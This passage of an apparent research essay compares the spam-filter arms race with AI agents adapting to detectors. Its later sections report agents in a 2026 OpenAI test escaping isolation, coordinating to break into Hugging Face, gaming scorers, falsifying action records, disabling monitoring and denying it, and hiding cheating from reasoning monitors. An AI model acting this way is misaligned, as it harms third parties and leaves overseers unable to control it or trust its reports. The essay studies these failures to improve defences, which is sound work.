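The combined odds are 19 × 9 × 0.25 = 42.75 to 1 in favour of spam, or a probability of 97.7%. Graham's filter blocked anything above 90%. Unlike a rule against "click", this score also reflects the innocent word.

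Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, although these results covered only his own messages. The filter also found clues he had missed, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red. He told the interviewer Haskins that he hadn't invented this kind of filter, only a variant that worked well and was easy to build.

Cormack and Lynam (2006), in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, gave several filters the same real emails, one at a time in chronological order. *A Spam Filter Evaluation* quotes their conclusion that the best filters reduced spam from about 150 messages a day to about 2. Cormack and Lynam thought the risk of losing legitimate mail was minimal but hard to quantify.

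A statistical filter still learns from its failures, but nobody has to write a rule, because the filter updates its word counts when a user marks a message as spam. If spammers replace a letter in a suspicious word with a digit, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because legitimate mail almost never contains it. Graham also wanted each user to have separate counts, so that a spammer who got past one person's filter couldn't be sure of getting past anyone else's.

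### How spammers replied

Spammers tried to hide suspicious words from the filter. For example, they put invisible formatting code in the middle of "free", so that the reader saw the word but the filter processed only fragments. They also added innocent words. If the mortgage message includes "though", which has a p of 0.1, the odds fall from 42.75 to 4.75. The probability is then 82.6%, and the message gets through.

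One spam happened to get past Graham's filter in this way. It contained the names of several programming languages and "Morris", the name of a friend. Graham expected most other people's filters to catch it, because they would not treat those words as signs of legitimate email.

Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) measured how well spammers could evade filters by deliberately adding words typical of legitimate email. Without feedback from the filter, a spammer could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer to each. A spammer who could send test messages and see which were blocked needed only 30. Feedback therefore made adaptation much easier, which gives defenders a reason to hide their decisions.

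*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game in which each side chooses its best reply to the other. Suppose getting the mortgage message delivered is worth $3 to the spammer, and each added word costs $1 because it weakens the sales pitch. The spammer will then add "though" to get past the filter. A filter designed with these amounts in mind can apply a stricter test to messages that would look like spam with one word removed. It can ignore changes of four or more words, because they would cost the spammer more than delivery is worth.

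In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, a filter designed to account for the spammer's response did much better than an ordinary one. Designing filters this way is better than waiting for the next failure. However, the designers have to know which changes spammers can make and roughly how much each change would disadvantage them, so an unexpected trick may still work.

In 2002 the programmer Jeremy Bowers predicted that statistical filters would eventually fail and that spam would then overwhelm everyone. Four years later, in *The War On Spam*, he admitted he had been wrong. One explanation he considered was that spammers were no longer smart enough to attack the filters. If so, the filters' survival is weak evidence of how well they would work against a more capable adversary.

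### Did blocked techniques disappear?

If a rule makes attackers give up a technique for good, defenders can move on to the next one. Pu and Webb (2006) tested this by tracking how often spam matched each of 495 rules over time in SpamAssassin, a free filter that scores each message against its rules. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, repeated the study with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007.

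| What happened to the technique | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| It died out | 236 | 316 |
| It persisted | 64 | 197 |
| It fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern | 195 | 111 |

About half of the techniques died out in each study. This figure may overstate the rules' success, because Irwin and Friedman's method also counted techniques that were absent throughout as having died out. The difference between the studies in how many techniques persisted may mean little, because they used different versions of SpamAssassin and Pu and Webb didn't publish their exact classification method.

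Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) looked more directly at what happened after each rule came out. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, they ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. For every version except the newest, the new rules matched less and less spam after release. The January 2007 version matched more rules than any other version did on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

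Individual techniques varied a great deal.

| Technique | Share of spam before the rule | Share after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name consists of four numbers | 2% | 9% |

These figures don't prove that the rules caused the declines. Guerra and colleagues attribute the fall in one group of formatting tricks to effective filtering, but the fall began around the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's rule came out in 2004. Other filters may have started the decline, or spammers may have had other reasons to change.

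When spammers keep using the same technique, it can still help the defender, because the existing rule keeps catching it. In 2010 almost half of all spam belonged to a group that the two newest filter versions detected about 99% of the time. About another fifth was an older type that even the 2003 version mostly caught. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were using old software or still believed their methods worked. An earlier study that they cite, based on only 2,500 messages, called rapid change in spam a myth.

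In the five later versions, SpamAssassin's developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268, so the total fell from 655 to 475. Removing rules kept the filter manageable but may have let old spamming methods return. One tactic that the 2007 version detected best became more common again in 2010, perhaps because spammers had noticed that the 2009 version detected it less well. Another group of messages had been common before 2002 and then nearly disappeared. Even the best of the six versions caught only a third of them, probably because the developers no longer thought them worth a rule. Guerra and colleagues recommend using old and new filters together.

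The developers were also slow to respond. They seem to have written rules mainly for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. One kind began to grow in 2007, but the first version of the filter that could detect it came out in June 2009, and spammers needed much less time than that to change a subject line.

### Misleading a system that learns

A defender who learns from attacks lets the attacker choose some of the training examples. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) demonstrated this against Polygraph, a system the same three researchers had built to generate worm signatures. Most learning methods assume that examples come from an indifferent source or a helpful teacher, but here they come from what the paper calls a "malicious teacher".

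Suppose a shop writes a description of shoplifters from its security recordings. If the first ten thieves all wear red hats, the description may include the hat, and the eleventh thief can leave the hat at home. The shop identified the thieves correctly, but it mistook something they chose to show for a necessary part of the theft.

Newsome and colleagues found that a worm could exploit this weakness even when the defender labelled every sample correctly. In one scenario, Polygraph would normally have stopped the worm after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines, but the worm could infect 33% first by misleading the learning process. Among 350,000 vulnerable machines, that would be 115,500 infections instead of 1,750. These results came from simulations and tests, not worms spreading on the internet, and the scenario was otherwise favourable to the defender. Even so, they show how much Valizadeh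 and van Dijk's model may leave out by assuming the attacker's samples aren't designed to mislead.

The paper also explains how the same approach could work against statistical spam filters. Defenders can find out which features an attack needs, as the shop could by asking whether someone can steal without a hat. They can also produce some of the training examples themselves. Both remedies take extra work when the defender most wants to respond quickly.

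### Shortening the defender's response

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe how Facebook dealt with spam, fake accounts and phishing, which means tricking people into revealing their passwords. In March 2011 its system made 25 billion checks a day. The paper divides the contest into four phases, which can repeat indefinitely:

1. The attack begins and nobody has noticed it.
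2. The defender has noticed the attack and is preparing a response.
3. The response works, but the attacker hasn't realised this yet.
4. The attacker has realised and is looking for a way around the response.

The attack does its damage in phases 1 and 2, so the defender tries to shorten them and to lengthen phases 3 and 4. Facebook used reports from users to notice attacks sooner. It had once needed to install new code on thousands of machines for each new check, so its engineers created a language for rules that they could load while the system was running.

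To lengthen phase 3, Facebook sometimes let a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else. To lengthen phase 4, it favoured evidence that was hard for attackers to change. For instance, when Facebook blocked phishing messages by their text, attackers varied the wording. Facebook then looked at the network addresses the messages came from, which forced attackers to send them through hijacked computers around the world.

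The timeline below is hypothetical and gives the length of each phase in days.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Share of time the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow defender | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Defender notices and responds faster | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| Defender also hides the response and uses evidence that is costly to change | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| Same defender, but the attacker automates phases 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 80% |

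In the last row the attacker does better than against the slow defender, even though the defence is as good as in the row above. The cycle takes two and a half days instead of ten, so the defender has to produce about 146 responses a year instead of 36. If each response is a new rule, false alarms will accumulate about four times as fast.

Real attacks on Facebook could move faster than this. In one phishing attack, stolen accounts sent messages that helped steal more accounts, and the system detected the attack in the eighth hour. Stein and colleagues would rather respond today with a 2% false alarm rate, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it affects 100,000. This makes sense if the defender can easily restore a wrongly blocked message. The policy would be riskier for an automatic response like CrowdStrike's, where one faulty update disabled millions of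 computers.

### An experiment with adaptive malware

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) studied the relative speed of attacker and defender by building both in an isolated laboratory. The attacker was malware that could vary its behaviour, and the main defender was a detector trained to recognise normal activity. In 12 tests against fixed rules, the malware set off no alarms. A defence that looked for suspicious behaviour found and shut down all nine variants. Luo then allowed more of the malware's characteristics to vary, and one of the next eight variants completed its tasks and survived all three of its ten-minute runs.

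Luo nevertheless thinks defenders have the advantage. They can train on hundreds of thousands of recorded events without risk, whereas the malware can only test a change by risking discovery. Each update to the detector also makes some of what the attacker has learned obsolete, so Luo recommends frequent small updates.

The argument is weaker if attackers can practise in private. Luo's malware passed a test against four unmodified security systems on an isolated machine, and a criminal could run the same kind of test. The advantage may therefore depend on keeping the detector away from attackers, which is impossible for a product anyone can buy.

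Luo also concludes that fixed rules put no pressure on malware to adapt, which is true of rules that never match anything, like those in the 12 tests. But SpamAssassin's rules did match spam, and many of the techniques they detected then became less common.

Detectors that learn what is normal can also fall behind, because normal activity changes. The experiment's detector caught 93% of the malware's activity, but on a new machine it also flagged 3.84% of harmless events. On a public set of recordings from another network, it raised no false alarms on harmless activity from the period it had trained on, but it flagged between 5% and 24% of harmless activity from about a week later. One researcher ran the experiment, with a few short runs per variant, so it shows that an adaptive program can get past a behavioural detector but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

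### Why email remained usable

Filters have done much better than Bowers predicted. Google (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of content rules from that of other defences.

Sender authentication is one of those other defences. Mail servers used to accept whatever address a sender claimed to have. The owner of an internet domain can now publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, add a digital signature to each message, and tell other servers what to do with messages that fail both checks. Google reported that requiring some form of authentication had cut the unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%. Spam may have fallen by less or more than that, since some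 of those messages were legitimate and some spammers will have started to authenticate their mail.

A spammer can register a domain and pass every check, so authentication doesn't show that a message is welcome. Authentication does make reputation more useful, because a provider can keep a record of each domain's behaviour and spammers can't easily use another domain's good record. Since 2024 Google has also required bulk senders to keep complaints below a set rate. This limit doesn't require a description of what spam looks like, so rewording a message doesn't help the sender.

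Filters also worked because spammers needed to make a profit. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a catalogue sent by post. Suppose a spammer pays $200 to send 10 million messages and earns $10 from each response. Without filters, 150 responses bring in $1,500. If filters block more than about 87% of the messages, the spammer loses money and has a reason to stop, even though more than a million messages could still arrive.

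Sending spam could be so cheap that filters alone didn't end the business. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took control of part of a network of hijacked computers and recorded 28 attempted purchases from almost 350 million messages. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu still call spam a persistent problem, though they note that some people took a later fall in volume as a sign that the business was dying.

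Other defenders targeted how spammers got paid. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) bought goods advertised in spam and traced where the money went. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, copied luxury goods and software in their study. A seller can replace a blocked web address within minutes, but finding another bank takes much longer and costs more. Similarly, Bianco's pyramid ranks attackers' tools and behaviour as harder to replace than their addresses.

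Brand owners and card companies then began to get sellers' accounts closed. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, found that this could seriously disrupt sales when brand owners persisted. Sellers adapted to this too, for example by screening customers more carefully to avoid test purchases, but each change made it harder to serve real customers.

Email providers could also tolerate mistakes while they adapted. If Gmail blocks 99.9% of unwanted messages, or 15 billion a day, about 15 million still get through. Most take a second or two to delete, although a successful phishing message can do far more harm. The same block rate would be much less reassuring against an agent that tried to delete live data 1,000 times a year, because one attempt would be expected to succeed.

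Blocking 87% of an AI agent's attempts might also only make it try more often, since its developers pay for its search.

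## Whether AI agents adapt to detectors

Spammers and virus writers were people who noticed that a method had stopped working and thought of another. An AI agent's behaviour can change after a defender adds a rule in at least four ways:

- A person misusing the agent tries again with a different request.
- Training rewards bad acts that the detector doesn't flag, so they become more common.
- The agent works out during a task what the detector looks for.
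- The agent learns this from other agents.

Only the human attacker closely resembles the adversaries in the security record. The other changes can happen even if nobody wants to defeat the defence.

### People who try again

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested how well four leading models resist people who want help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

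| Model | Estimated cost of finding such a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for computer attacks, $58 for one that worked in every area |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

These results support building defences from past failures. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class that other developers already defend against, and FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady work.

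However, the headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, skilled attackers who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many jailbreaks. Other defences have done much worse against adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against such attackers, who got past most of them over 90% of the time.

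If one model refuses a request, the person can also try another model. FAR.AI expects attackers to do this, so a better safeguard on Claude may send some of them to Grok rather than stop them.

FAR.AI tested misuse by people, not what agents do on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in this comparison, but agents running on it took part in the Hugging Face break-in that month. OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test that led to the break-in, so the two results don't conflict. But a model's resistance to harmful requests is a poor predictor of whether it will stay within its limits when nobody has asked it to do harm.

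### Training that rewards what goes unflagged

Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a high score. If cheating earns a high score and a detector misses it, training makes that kind of cheating more common.

Suppose developers have 100 candidate policies, or ways for an agent to choose its actions. Ninety are honest, nine cheat in ways the detector flags, and one cheats in a way it misses. If the developers remove the nine flagged policies, the share that cheat falls from 10% to 1.1% (1 in 91), and the share the detector flags falls to zero.

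Training continues, and cheating still earns more than honest work. If the remaining cheat's odds against the honest policies double each round, its share after n rounds is

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 90).

| | True cheating | Cheating the detector reports |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 9% |
| After removing the flagged policies | 1.1% | 0% |
| After 3 more rounds | 8% | 0% |
| After 5 | 26% | 0% |
| After 7 | 59% | 0% |

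The detector has not changed, but the share of cheating it catches has fallen from 90% to zero because the developers removed everything it could recognise.

The developers could instead use the detector only to observe. The next table compares the results after seven rounds, assuming that all ten cheats gain at the same rate if nobody intervenes.

| What the developers do | True cheating | Cheating the detector reports |
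|---|---|---|
| Observe and do nothing | 93% | 84% |
| Remove flagged policies | 59% | 0% |
| Observe, then repair the tasks so that cheating gains nothing | 10% | 9% |

Doing nothing leads to the most cheating, but the developers can see it and would presumably stop the training long before the seventh round. If they remove flagged policies, most of the remaining policies cheat, but the detector doesn't flag them. Repairing the tasks works best here, and the detector still measures cheating about as well as at the start.

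The developers could do even better by repairing the tasks and then removing the flagged policies, which would keep true cheating at 1.1%. But they would need a different detector to find the remaining cheat. The example also assumes that an undetectable cheat exists from the start and spreads quickly, neither of which is certain in practice.

Using a detector to observe models and using it to train them differ only in degree. A company that discards a flagged model and releases an unflagged one is also selecting for whatever the detector misses. But it makes such a choice a few times a year, while training adjusts a model many thousands of times.

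In experiments reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a language model trained against a monitor of its reasoning could learn to keep cheating without revealing it in that reasoning.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI writes that it found some of the same elements in the training of the main model behind the incident. Cheating rose over the training runs, as did attempts to probe systems outside the agent's task. Some of these attempts earned a reward. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it, and training reinforced this behaviour.

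OpenAI also says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed. That is useful, but the developers in the example could say the same after removing the nine flagged policies. OpenAI's review shows that training rewarded misconduct nobody had stopped, but not that training taught the agents to evade a particular detector.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that many agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning, even though it would also have given them away. METR isn't sure why. One possible explanation it suggests is that OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning, so the agents had never learned that their reasoning could get them penalised.

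If that is right, the monitors that read agents' reasoning work partly because developers have not used them to train the agents. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It now plans to run such monitors throughout training and to use other models to lower an agent's reward for misconduct. The monitors will probably stay informative for longer if OpenAI keeps them separate from these penalties.

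### What an agent works out during a task

An agent can also change its behaviour within a single task, without further training. In the simplest case, it responds to a rule in its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating, another prohibited it, and the strictest listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

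Instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the system that ran the test.

This shift looks like agents moving to the nearest unblocked strategy, although the instructions only prohibited cheating and didn't prevent it. At most about a quarter (8.5 / 33.0) of the original cheating could have moved elsewhere, assuming every remaining case replaced one that the instructions deterred. This limit is an average over all the models and would be too low if agents hid some of their cheating.

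The agents that broke into Hugging Face went further and responded to a detector that didn't exist. In their test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the code without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing the test, and wrongly concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the code.

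According to METR, OpenAI hadn't included this check, and the simple cheat would have worked. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort.

OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to steal. METR had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't check these classifications closely, and many agents had several motives. If METR is right, much of the attack was an attempt to get past a detector.

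The imaginary check stopped agents from using the easiest cheat and gave them a reason to try something much more harmful, which are both effects that people expect from a real rule. Keeping a detector's details secret may therefore not prevent adaptation, since agents can act on a guess. OpenAI might have had less trouble if the agents had known how weak the scorer was, though they would then have cheated on the test itself.

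### A blocked route and its replacement

The same incident is also the best public example of AI agents finding a new route after a developer blocked one. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software through a shared internal service.

| Date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on the shared service, and a message board develops |
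| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the service and blocks the weaknesses it has found |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different weakness and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
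| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and shuts down the message board |

The repair on 5–6 July blocked the methods it covered, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed soon after the rebuild. But Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem, and that the agents recreated the board two days later by a completely different mechanism. A log of known failures would have recorded the repair as a success just before the most serious failure.

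This counts as adaptation in the sense that the agents' behaviour changed after the defence did, but the published accounts don't establish that any agent knew about the repair. New agents may have searched for a way out again and found one that was still open. OpenAI notes that the model behind the new board had trained while the old one was available, so it may have learned the habit of looking for one. The difference between these explanations matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on a patch.

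METR concentrated on the period from 7 July, so the comparison between the two message boards rests on OpenAI's account. The alarm on 27 June also shows that detection wasn't the only problem. Staff had found the board more than a week before the repair, but the managers in charge of incident response didn't realise how significant the board was.

### What agents learn from one another

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. An agent that found something useful usually posted it for the others, including those working on different tasks.

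Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out how the scoring worked. Other agents recruited them to do this, preferring those that had little time left or had already spoiled their chances. Luo argues that defenders have the advantage because malware can test a change only by risking discovery. That argument is weaker against a group of agents, because one member can take the risk and all of them can benefit.

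Suppose a defender stops each agent at its first alarm, and each new method has a 5% chance of getting past the defences. Without sharing, each agent has a 5% chance of success. If agents take turns and share the first method that works, every later agent can use it to get through.

| Number of agents | Expected successes without sharing | Expected successes with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | about 8 |
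| 100 | 5 | about 81 |

The last column assumes that the defender doesn't notice the first success. If the defender notices it and blocks the method before the next agent can use it, sharing it gives the agents much less of an advantage. Deploying rules quickly is therefore especially valuable against agents that communicate, provided the defender can detect the first success.

METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting another agent to a human, and none did so. Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. But most agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

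There is less evidence about sharing in other settings. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. The Hugging Face agents had unusual conditions for cooperation, since thousands ran at once, many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together when given a tool for it. A company that runs a few agents in separate systems faces less risk from this kind of adaptation.

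### How much of this is deception

The break-in involved deception, mainly of an automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified some of them. In every case METR saw, agents that explained this interest wanted to fool the scorer, not a person. Agents seldom considered how to avoid detection by people, and the clearest examples of them doing so involved the organisations they were attacking. For instance, one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

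The false records that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and METR acknowledges that its search could have missed more skilful tampering. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. They may be describing different sets of logs. Anyone using agents' records as evidence needs to know which ones the agents could alter.

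In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be harmless persistence taken too far, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

This disclosure isn't clear evidence that the agents adapted to a rule, because they apparently thought they were following instructions rather than avoiding a block. The false denial may have been deception or a mistake. An agent that can switch off a detector doesn't need to learn how to evade it, so developers should put monitoring where agents have no permission to change it.

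Asking agents what they did is a weak check. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted to the action but said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

More recent models may cheat less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the share of test runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs (Gray Swan, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*), while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, 0.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9% (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато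 менше, ніж конкуренти*).

The wide range of cheating rates suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes a low rate more informative than one from a detector that developers have trained against. But the rates don't show whether agents adapt to detectors, because Gray Swan measured how often agents took a shortcut, not what they did after someone blocked it.

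The rates also do not measure deception, although some of the cheating may have involved it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The omission could be concealment or poor reporting.

### What developers can do that other defenders can't

Developers have several advantages over the people who fought spam and viruses. They can record everything an agent does, and often its reasoning. METR traced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board to agents whose transcripts it had. Bilge and Dumitras, by contrast, had to reconstruct old attacks from records of downloads.

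METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. Many were millions of tokens long. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. The model made mistakes and sometimes accepted the agents' point of view. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but couldn't rule this out.

Developers can also run the same agent again under different conditions and measure how its behaviour changes, which nobody can do with a criminal gang. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often its agents attacked systems outside their task. In early experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial coding product.

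Repeated runs could measure substitution, which a log of blocked acts doesn't show. For example, a developer could run an agent 1,000 times with a rule against dropping database tables and 1,000 times without it.

| | Runs in which a table is dropped | Runs in which records are overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 100 | 10 |
| With the rule | 0 | 25 |

The rule prevents 100 dropped tables but leads to 15 more overwrites, so about 15% of blocked attempts led to another harmful act. If a dropped table costs $1,000 and an overwrite costs $5,000, the total harm falls from $150,000 to $125,000. The rule is worth having, but this $25,000 reduction is only a quarter of the $100,000 we would estimate by counting blocked commands alone.

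This method works only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use, but Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evasive Intelligence* that agents may recognise a test and behave better in it, as some malware does. The method also requires a way to detect the substitutes, such as checking the database directly. Even so, a developer would learn much more about a rule from this method than from counting how often the rule had blocked something.

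Developers can also retrain an agent, which email providers could never do to spammers, or withdraw it. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the break-in and restricted access to it, but several days later the company found another version from the same family still running.

Material that an agent leaves behind can remain usable after the agent is gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator rights. Withdrawing the first model wouldn't have prevented this unless OpenAI had also cleaned up the service.

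Agents also have advantages over human attackers. Many copies can run at once, though they probably share the same weaknesses. They can work quickly. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A copy that gets caught has little to lose if its run was about to end, whereas a human attacker may go to prison.

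Outsiders have fewer ways than developers to watch for misbehaving agents. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose in *Signals in the Noise* that outsiders look for behavioural signatures, such as an agent doing far more than its task requires or using great technical skill for a trivial purpose. The experts they interviewed thought these were among the most useful signs. But nobody has yet tested the signatures on real cases of AI systems escaping human control, because no such case had been confirmed when the paper came out in June 2026. The Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later seems to show both signatures, so its records could provide a first test. Researchers would also need records of honest agents working hard on difficult tasks, to find out how often the signatures would raise false alarms.
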